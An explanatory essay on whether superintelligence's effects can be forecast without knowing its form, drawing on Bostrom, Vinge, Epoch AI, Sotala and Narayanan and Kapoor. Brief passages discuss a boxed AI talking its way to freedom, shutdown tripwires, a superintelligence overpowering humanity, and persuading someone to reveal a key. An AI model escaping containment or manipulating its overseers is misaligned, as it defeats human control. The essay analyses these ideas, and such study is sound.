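# Is it possible to forecast the effects of superintelligence without knowing its exact form?

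## What is being forecast, and what is unknown about it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some of the world's largest companies are trying to. There is a growing literature on what would follow if they succeeded, with forecasts that include faster economic growth, new medicines, new weapons and perhaps the end of human control over events. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would work, what goals it would have, or whether it would be one system or many. Some people conclude that its effects cannot be forecast, while others think that a good part of the forecast does not depend on those details.

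The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularize the term "superintelligence", defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Words like "much" and "vastly" don't set an exact threshold.

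*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence more exactly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs at most a tenth of their time. With 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 person-years of work done within a year. A group that large is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem and would always match the system. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues expect the laws of physics and the limits of computation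 to limit even a system that did qualify, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do a skilled professional's cognitive work about as well as that person, is a much lower bar. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, proposes a practical test of whether the system can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching a skilled professional.

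The AI of late 2026 does not fall clearly on either side of that line. AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as human-level. In a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a recent test that shows how uneven the models' abilities are. Each model had to work out how an unknown material conducts heat, using a simulator and a few experiments of its own design. When the simulator left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

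### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: systems that are faster than humans, more numerous, or better in the quality of their thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

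A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since five years is about 44,000 hours and a ten-thousandth of that is a little over four hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that physics allows such a speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed a thousand switching steps in sequence to do the work of a single neural firing, it could still run through human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human. They intend this to illustrate what is physically possible, and it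 leaves open whether anyone will find the right program to run.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes this definition from Bostrom's book. Companies, governments and academic fields are weak present-day versions. A true example would be a research institute with a hundred million AI scientists, each no cleverer than a good human one. Such a system does best on jobs that divide into parts that can be done at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of a job that does not divide well, since one person sped up tenfold finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one.

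A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be faster than they are at other work. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not discover calculus by thinking for longer or working in larger groups, and humans might be similarly unable to solve some problems that a superintelligence could. This is the hardest of the three kinds of superintelligence to reason about, because nobody can list the thoughts that humans are unable to have.

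Writers disagree about how much the differences matter in the long run. Bostrom grants that each kind has its own "direct reach", the tasks it is good at by itself. But he holds that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Wilks (2019), in a lecture, called this conclusion odd and doubted that it holds for greatly speeded-up intelligence. If Bostrom is right, forecasters who look far enough ahead need not settle which kind comes first. If Wilks's doubt is sound, a mind that is merely fast might never manage certain tasks, even if it ran for a very long time.

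### Form, capability and effect

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate three things. The *form* of a system is how its makers build and organise it: its architecture, its goals, and whether it is one system or many. Its *capability* is what it can do, how well and how quickly. Its *effect* is what its existence changes in the world.

Bostrom's chapter "Forms of Superintelligence" distinguishes three kinds, mainly by capability. *Superintelligence 5* also observes that these are ways for intelligence to be better, and that a system's form could vary in many other respects, such as whether it pursues goals and whether it is nice or nasty. Genewein and colleagues imagine a collective of nearly identical copies that continuously share what they learn, and also a market of very different specialists and generalists. Another possibility is a society of digital minds that lives inside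 a simulated world and deals with the physical one mainly to obtain more computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, so even whether there is one or many may have no clear answer.

An effect can follow from a capability even when the form is unknown. Suppose one lorry supplies a town 60 kilometres from the nearest depot. It carries 20 tonnes and averages 60 kilometres an hour, so a round trip takes two hours, plus an hour for loading and unloading. In a twelve-hour day it can make four trips and deliver 80 tonnes. The calculation is the same whether the lorry runs on diesel, batteries or hydrogen. If the haulier replaces it with an unfamiliar make, and the town knows only that the new lorry is at least as large and as fast as the old one, the town can still conclude that it could deliver 80 tonnes a day.

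The lorry's effects also depend on things other than its load and speed. If the town's warehouse can take in only 50 tonnes a day, a faster lorry won't bring the town more than that. The noise and fumes depend on the engine, which is part of the lorry's form. And the haulier may prefer to send the lorry somewhere else. So to forecast a system's effects, we need to know its capabilities, something about the surroundings in which it will use them, and, for some questions, its form.

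The warehouse is a *bottleneck*, which in forecasts about AI means a step that more thinking does not speed up much, such as an experiment or the construction of a factory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but notes that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

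The *capability threshold* of a task is the minimum combination of thinking, data, equipment and time needed to do it. The threshold is the same whoever attempts the task. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) write that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever develops it. They complain that forecasters have thought hard about how good AIs might become but have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies are to develop.

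A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger question. Suppose two people disagree about whether superintelligence would transform manufacturing within five years, and each would change sides if they turned out to be wrong about how many years of laboratory work a certain technology requires. That question is a crux for both of them, and they can argue about it without agreeing on what a superintelligence would look like.

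### A billion AIs in place of one unknown

The technology in such arguments is very often molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. It became the standard test case because it would be enormously powerful if it worked, nobody has achieved it, and writers on superintelligence have long used it to illustrate what a greater intellect could invent. In the forum discussion *For FAI*, one participant worries that the example will put off physicists and others who are uncomfortable with explanations that seem to invoke magic. That worry is a reason to examine the case in detail, since whether the technology counts as engineering or magic depends on where the capability threshold lies.

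The reasoning in the billion-AI thought experiment is much like the town's reasoning about the unfamiliar lorry. One asks what a billion human-level AIs could accomplish, and takes the answer as a minimum for any superintelligence more capable than they are. This inference is the lower-bound argument. The result is a *conditional forecast*, which describes what follows if a stated assumption holds. Here the assumption is about how many AIs there are and how capable each one is. The forecast does not require that anyone will ever run exactly a billion such systems, or that a superintelligence would resemble them.

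The idea has no single author and belongs to a family of arguments that replace an unfamiliar mind with familiar ones. An early example is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). A human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 receives images from another universe, one every ten years. Its scientists work out that universe's physics, and their descendants eventually trick one of its inhabitants into mixing the contents of some vials, which assemble themselves into nanomachines. The final stage, from first conversation to nanomachines, takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that the feat is possible, and it gives the humans a great deal of time to think. It is relevant here because it uses humans to stand in for a superintelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explained that readers who imagine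 a superintelligence in a box, watching a webcam, picture a ghost that does not know how to interpret an image. If they instead imagine thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades, they begin to apply their own ingenuity to the problem.

Later versions replace the Einsteins with AIs of ordinary human ability. *Superintelligence 5* poses the research question of how much faster growth and technological progress would become if "merely a huge number of human-level agents" joined the economy. Karnofsky's post for Cold Takes argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity through their numbers and resources, without being superintelligent. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

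In response to the complaint that superintelligence is too hard to model, Denain and Ho suppose there are a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too. If they probably could not, the reason points to a crux. The wider method they recommend in Epoch AI's newsletter is to define one technology concretely, state some assumptions about the AIs, such as their number, speed and access to physical equipment, and estimate how long the AIs would need or what resources they would use. Their AIs are more capable than human-level ones, if "human-level" means as good as a skilled professional. A billion top experts might manage a task that a billion ordinary professionals could not, so assuming ordinary professionals gives a more cautious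 minimum estimate of what superintelligence could do.

All these versions rest on a claim about what currently limits invention. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If so, a billion additional minds should change a great deal, and quickly. Denain and Ho ask whether a shortage of very able workers is really the main obstacle to the most futuristic technologies, and they answer that nobody knows for sure.

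## Is superintelligence too hard to model?

Writers use the billion-AI thought experiment to answer people who say that superintelligence is too hard to model. Those people mean different things. Some mean that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. Others mean that today's concepts will not fit whatever arrives, or that the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to matter much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that "more intelligent than humans" refers to a single quantity. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each casts doubt on a different kind of forecast.

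### Predicting the moves of a smarter mind

The best-known version of the objection comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the difficulty first, because they try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. He wrote that they could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations ran into a nearby "opaque wall across the future".

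*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot know them all. If the same holds for engineering or politics, nobody can write down in advance what a superintelligence will invent or how it will negotiate.

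*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an awkward problem for people who warn about superintelligence. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, the route does not require a superhuman mind, but a vague scenario invites the complaint that nobody ever explains how things would go wrong. Nielsen still thinks we can predict some limits on a superintelligence. It could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. He thinks it probably could not find fast methods for the hard problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, although nobody has proved that such methods do not exist.

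Vinge himself made forecasts about superintelligence, including one about attempts to keep a superhuman machine locked up. Suppose a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that ten years of the prisoner's time pass in about five minutes of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

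Vinge called this kind of fast thinker "weakly superhuman" and distinguished it from strong superhumanity, which is close to what Bostrom later called quality superintelligence. He doubted that a dog's mind, even if greatly sped up, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind. A billion human-level AIs are superhuman only in roughly this weak sense.

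Five years later, a group of futurists debated the wall by email (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). One of them, the programmer Hal Finney, responded to the popular comparison that humans will understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand humans. He argued that insects predict humans rather well. A butterfly has no concept of a collector, but by instinctively avoiding large animals, it in effect predicts what matters to it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived on human habits they know nothing about. By the same comparison, humans could expect to predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing almost everything that went on inside them.

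In his reply to critics, Vinge revised his claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, had little objection to that wording and accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also said he liked to speculate about the world after superintelligence, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. In an earlier passage, quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he wrote that extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied". This is milder than the talk of a wall, and it is a reason to look for better models.

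In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose one such model: Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They cannot predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them.

Chess players have a formula for this kind of prediction. Each player has an Elo rating, which the chess authorities calculate from past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

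1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect roughly one point from a hundred games. The best programs lead the best humans by about 800 points, though this comparison is rough because the two groups rarely play each other. Using the formula requires no knowledge of openings or tactics.

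Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person who knows the rules of chess still does not know all their consequences. This is why someone can be sure of a game's result but unsure of the moves, even though the rules fully determine which moves lead to which results. When a much stronger player makes a surprising move, the surprise is evidence that the weaker player had missed a consequence of the rules. The weaker player should therefore become more pessimistic rather than assume that the opponent has blundered.

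### What the chess comparison assumes

We know that Stockfish's goal is to win at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that smarter AIs will more reliably achieve whatever goals they pursue. If a forecaster does not know a system's goal, the comparison with Stockfish supports only the prediction that the system will tend to achieve it.

Skill must also decide the contest. Any careful adult can draw every game of noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence could not beat one. In chess, skill decides the result only when both sides start with similar material. In 2016 the chess program Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a small advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn, and still won the match 2½–1½. In 2020 Komodo played six games without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1. Strong players also generally win unhurried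 games against a program that starts without its queen.

However, the handicap a program can overcome depends partly on how it was trained. The developers of another program, Leela, have trained versions specifically to play with pieces missing. These versions keep the position complicated, which gives a human opponent many chances to make mistakes. In fast games, they have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight and many amateurs after starting without a queen.

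The Elo formula can also represent a handicap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is rated 800 points above its opponent, but playing without one of its pieces is equivalent to lowering its rating by 1,000 points. It is then effectively 200 points behind, and its expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.24. A superintelligence that began with no factories, money or allies would be like a player missing several pieces. So anyone who forecasts that it would win a conflict with humanity needs to estimate both its advantage in skill and its disadvantage in resources.

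That estimate is harder to make outside chess. A rating summarises many past games, and there is no comparable record for a superintelligence. Chess also limits what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't knock the board over. Nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the real world. A superintelligence might find resources its opponents hadn't considered, so it is risky to rely on a handicap that looks large.

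### Concepts that may not fit what arrives

A forecaster who understands how skill decides contests could still be wrong about whether anything like a contest is coming. This doubt came up in a May 2011 phone call about whether the Singularity Institute, a small research group, was doing useful work on the safety of future AI. On the call were Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Dario Amodei, who would later head Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the call together with six weeks of emails.

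Tallinn wanted the institute to develop safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed. His comparison was about designing tools, which is harder than forecasting effects. In 1968, the computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor forecast that people would form communities through computers based on shared interests, wherever they lived, although nobody in the 1960s could have designed Facebook.

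Amodei's doubt went further. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different than expected, and that the actions associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the leading possibility was that they would not apply at all to what actually happened.

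Tallinn argued instead from the effects of human intelligence, which he said had disrupted the planet over the past hundred thousand years. He found it hard to imagine that people could create systems as far above humans as humans are above insects without the world changing completely. This forecast requires almost no assumptions about the form of superintelligence, but it is correspondingly vague and is no guide to what to prepare for.

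In the emails, Karnofsky described the form of AI he thought most likely. It would work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. The program would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome against the user's wishes and display the best action without carrying it out. Tallinn objected that anyone could turn such an adviser into an agent by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly requested the best next step and carried it out.

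Later events have tested parts of this exchange. Karnofsky expected that people would first work out how humans make predictions and then run the same procedure on better hardware. Developers instead trained large networks on human writing, and they do not fully understand the resulting procedures. He also expected most AI to keep advising people, but companies now sell agents that act on their users' behalf. Tallinn expected developers to use early AIs to program later ones, because software teams are always looking for programming talent. Developers now do this routinely. Tallinn could predict this without knowing how the AI would work, by assuming that it could program and knowing something about employers.

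The two also disagreed about how to count assumptions. Tallinn gave the Google Maps scenario a probability below 10 per cent simply because it required so many things to be true together. Karnofsky answered that one can rephrase any prediction as a long list of conditions. Both were right, and forecasts of effects tend to be more probable than forecasts of form. If a forecast of form needs five independent details, each 80 per cent likely, its probability is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. To forecast an effect, one can add up its probability across forms. Suppose four forms are each 20 per cent likely, only one of them can occur, and each would produce the effect three times out of four. The effect then has a probability of at least 60 per cent, although no single form is likely.

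The addition helps only if the list of forms covers most of what might happen. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write such a list. In one of his last emails in the exchange, he called it a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that the conversation would seem silly in fifty years for reasons nobody could yet foresee. Nobody can rule this out, but it lowers confidence in every forecast of the distant future, including one that AI will change little.

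Forecasters can rely less on concepts of AI by asking about the physical world first. Nielsen sets AI aside and imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on physics and present technology. Nielsen then asks whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe. He fears it could, but stresses that it might be far cleverer than humans and still know far less than the oracle. Capability thresholds also separate these two questions.

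### A chaotic world

Others think the world itself is hard for any mind to predict. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reviewed Bostrom's book in *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) and remarked that it is difficult to predict over the thirty-year timescales it uses. He thinks the same difficulty limits AI itself. Kaj Sotala replies to him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), where he quotes the argument and finds a similar one in earlier work by Anderson. The argument is that small uncertainties accumulate as one looks further ahead, until things become "too misty to compute any more". Extra computing power does not help past that point, which limits how intelligently anything can act.

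Weather forecasting shows how such a limit works. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. To keep the forecast useful for two more days, the forecaster must halve the error in the initial measurements. Even a superintelligence would have to halve that error ten times to gain twenty days, which means measuring about a thousand times more precisely.

Neither better instruments nor greater intelligence can remove the error entirely. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaotic systems magnify small differences, so in them this uncertainty can grow surprisingly fast until the motion of visible objects is unpredictable.

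Human history may be even harder to predict than the weather. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Kahneman and Klein were commenting on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no more accurately than ordinary newspaper readers. They concluded that the task was impossible, so the experts were not to blame.

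Sotala accepts that the limits are real but denies that their existence shows humans are near them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to lead. Volunteers estimated the probability that events such as a North Korean missile launch or a Greek exit from the European Union would happen before a given date. The organisers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 2 × 0.5², or 0.5.

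At the end of the first year the best forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the other participants scored 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Someone who gave the correct answer the same probability every time would score 0.37 with a probability of about 57 per cent, 0.25 with about 65 per cent and 0.07 with about 81 per cent. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

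Among humans, better methods roughly tripled how far ahead a forecaster could see at a given accuracy. Sotala argues that AI could extend this further. According to Klein, people's mental simulations hold about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can hold thousands of variables. An AI could also pursue many lines of research at once and share the results among them. In the first year of the tournament, forecasters who worked in teams and shared information improved on comparable individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 points, even though each member had to read much of the same material. What counts as unpredictable can also change, as it did with the weather, which was mostly a matter of guesswork before modern meteorology.

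These figures count against the claim that ordinary people are close to the limit, but they are much weaker evidence about how far the best people are from it. The questions changed from year to year, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 may be partly due to easier questions. No score can go below 0, so a superintelligence answering the second year's questions could have improved on the superforecasters by at most 0.07 points. There may be little left to gain on questions about the next few months. Any large advantage would have to appear on harder questions or on longer-range ones, where chaos also makes prediction more difficult. Sotala concludes only that one cannot rule out a rapid rise in what AI can do.

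Many tasks also require little long-range prediction. A navigator cannot say how high the waves will be next week, but can still cross an ocean by correcting the ship's course. Engineers build machines from parts whose behaviour they can calculate. Sotala makes a related point about rare and shocking events, quoting Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They have no evidence that superforecasters can foresee events like the attacks of September 11, 2001, but think superforecasters could have answered many questions about what would follow, such as whether the United States would threaten military action against the Taliban. A system that responds quickly and well to surprises can accomplish a great deal without predicting them, though it may still have to wait for experiments.

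### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure when predicting AI's effects on the world, though the other objections take it for granted. They think power matters instead, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, humans have gained power mostly by using tools, and AI is another tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

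They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A reader commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggested why extra intelligence might not help much with either task. The people whose behaviour an AI is trying to predict or change have their own goals. When something gets in their way, they work out what it is and act differently, so the behaviour the AI is dealing with keeps changing.

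The comparison with people using AI is fair because a superintelligence would not arrive in a world of unaided humans. Genewein and colleagues avoided this difficulty by limiting their experts to older technology. But a person with an AI can always match the AI by copying its answers, so the claim that AI never exceeds such a person is partly true by definition. In 1993 Vinge suggested admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments, hoping the combination would be better than either. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. The team still plays as well as the program, but nearly all of its skill comes from the program. If the human insists on checking every move, the team may also be slower than the program alone.

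Forecasting is a good test of the disagreement because Sotala expects AI to have room to improve there and Narayanan and Kapoor expect very little. Researchers can give an AI system and a team of trained people the same questions and compare their Brier scores. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, contends that events have already falsified, or will soon falsify, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It also grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Even if they are right about forecasting and persuasion, it would not follow that humans are near the limit in chemistry or engineering, where the objects of study do not adapt strategically.

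Their later writing puts less weight on particular predictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the core of their thesis as an account of cause and effect between AI and society. Because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, they see no need to look much further ahead than they already have. They compare themselves to people at the start of industrialisation, who could usefully have asked what an industrial world would be like, although it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Yudkowsky and Soares, with whom they agree on little else, draw a similar distinction between a game's result and its moves.

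Doubts about cause and effect challenge forecasts more seriously than the argument over definitions does. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. The change took a few decades, and he thinks it had little effect on productivity. He also discusses radiologists, whose work AI has not taken over, although nobody seems to have identified an ability in which they outperform it. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, a forecaster could know exactly what a system can do and still greatly overestimate how large its effects will be or how quickly they will arrive.

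### Actions and effects

Vinge's argument gives good reason to distrust forecasts of a superintelligence's specific actions, such as the particular invention or stratagem it would use. It doesn't rule out forecasting effects when we know the goal, skill matters to the outcome, and we can estimate what each side starts with. Chaos likewise makes it hard to predict particular events and their dates, both for humans now and for a superintelligence later. It limits a superintelligence's effects only where they depend on long-range prediction, as a plan to steer a country's politics for thirty years would.

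Amodei's doubt about concepts applies to both kinds of forecast. It is most damaging to detailed predictions of how an AI will behave, and least damaging to claims about what is physically possible and how much work it would take.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is directly about effects. They could grant that superintelligence is possible and still ask how much it would add to what people with ordinary AI tools were already doing, and how quickly anyone would put the addition to use. A forecaster therefore has to show more than that a billion human-level AIs could develop some technology in five years. If people with good software would have developed it in six, the AIs would have made only a year's difference.

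## How can human-level assumptions show what superintelligence could do at least?

To judge how much a superintelligence would add to what people with ordinary AI tools were already doing, a forecaster first needs an estimate of what it could do. The lower-bound argument gives a minimum:

1. A population of human-level AIs with certain resources could do task *T* by a certain date.
2. A superintelligence with the same resources could do whatever that population could, at least as soon.
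3. So a superintelligence with those resources could do *T* by that date.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. A forecaster who is unsure about both can still use the argument. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident that the population could do the task, and 90 per cent confident that a superintelligence could do whatever the population could. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 20 + 10 = 30 per cent, so the conclusion is at least 70 per cent likely. It may be even more likely, because a superintelligence might be able to do the task even if the population could not.

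### What the population could do

Since a human-level AI works about as well as a skilled professional, a forecaster can divide a task into jobs and find out how long professionals take to do each one. This gives an estimate of the task's capability threshold, which consists of thinking, data, equipment and time.

Suppose a medical agency wants a list of all the drug side effects that appear in ten million research papers, and a skilled reader needs an hour for each paper. The agency would need:

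- Thinking: ten million hours of skilled reading.
- Data: the full text of the ten million papers.
- Equipment: enough computers to run the AIs, and no laboratory.
- Time: about 42 days if 10,000 AIs share the work. Each reads 1,000 papers, which takes 1,000 hours without breaks.

People who read for 2,000 hours a year would need 5,000 person-years for the same job. 100,000 AIs would finish it in about four days, and ten million would finish it in an hour. Adding more AIs would not help unless several could divide up a single paper.

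So many different combinations of the four quantities are just enough for the task. Any group that has at least as much of each quantity as one of these combinations can do the task. More of the other quantities may not make up for a shortage of one. If publishers refuse to release half of the papers, for example, extra readers will not complete the list.

The estimate also depends on the method. Suppose the agency wants to know which papers contradict each other. Ten million papers make about 50 trillion pairs, and at a minute a pair, 10,000 AIs would need about 9,500 years. But if the AIs first sorted the papers by subject into groups of a thousand and compared only papers in the same group, they would have about 5 billion pairs to check and would finish in just under a year. They would miss contradictions between papers in different groups, but the agency might accept that. A forecaster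 who thought only of the slower method would greatly overestimate the threshold. That mistake is safe when estimating the least a superintelligence could do, because the true threshold can only be lower.

### Whether a superintelligence could do the same

Some definitions of superintelligence guarantee that a superintelligence could do whatever the population could, but only up to a certain population size. The definition that Genewein and colleagues use guarantees this for up to about 300,000 person-years of work, and the reading job is well within that limit. But a billion human-level AIs working for one year at human speed would do a billion person-years of work, over 3,000 times the limit. A system that only just met the definition might not match them.

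One reply to this difficulty is that a superintelligence with the same computers as the population, and the AIs' software, can run the human-level AIs and give them the job. It might have to stop some of its own processes to make room, but it would still have everything the population had. This reply works only if human-level AIs already exist or the superintelligence can make them, and if it controls the computers.

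Uneven ability is a more serious problem. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of general intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, which is a system's average performance over all the tasks a computer could represent, with more weight on simpler ones. They note that a real system's abilities may be "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which is possible even when the average is high.

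Suppose a project has five stages and fails if any stage fails. The human-level AIs succeed at each stage 80 per cent of the time, so their chance of completing the project is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Another system succeeds 99 per cent of the time at four stages but only 30 per cent of the time at the fifth. Its average success rate per stage is about 85 per cent, higher than the AIs' 80 per cent, but its chance of completing the project is 0.99⁴ × 0.3, or about 29 per cent.

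A superintelligence need only far exceed humans at "nearly all" cognitive tasks, so it could still have such a weakness. A forecaster applying the argument to a particular project should list the skills the project needs and check that the system is at least as good as a skilled human at each. A system with a weakness could also delegate the fifth stage to human-level AIs or hire people for it, provided it recognised that it needed help.

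The argument also depends on the condition "with the same resources". A laboratory's staff might run experiments for a million AI assistants that they trusted, but refuse to run them for a superintelligence that frightened them. The superintelligence would then have less equipment than the assistants did, and the argument would not apply.

Even when the argument applies, it concerns only what a superintelligence could do. The system might have no reason to compile a list of side effects, or its owners might forbid it from doing so. Predicting what it would do requires knowing something about its goals and the people who control it.

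### Why "yes" tells us more than "no"

Any superintelligence that matches the population could do every task the population could do. But the population's limits don't show what a more capable system could do, just as the limits of Bostrom's chimpanzees don't show what Newton could discover.

It is also harder to be sure of a "no". One workable plan is enough to show that the population could do the task, but to show that it could not, a forecaster has to rule out every plan, including those that only a large number of skilled AIs might think of. When engineers see no way to build something within five years, they usually haven't shown that it can't be done.

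If physical law prevents human-level AI from doing something, it also prevents superintelligence from doing it. For example, a cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. Landauer's principle, one of several limits on superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues list, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If an ordinary computer erased just one bit for each key it tried, it would need about 3 × 10^56 joules to try them all, more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give out in its lifetime.

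This calculation holds for any level of intelligence, but it rules out only one method. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the cipher or persuade someone to hand over the key, and a quantum computer would need far fewer steps. Genewein and colleagues' list of limits also includes the speed of light and the time it takes to build things. They find that the full list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could, for example, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

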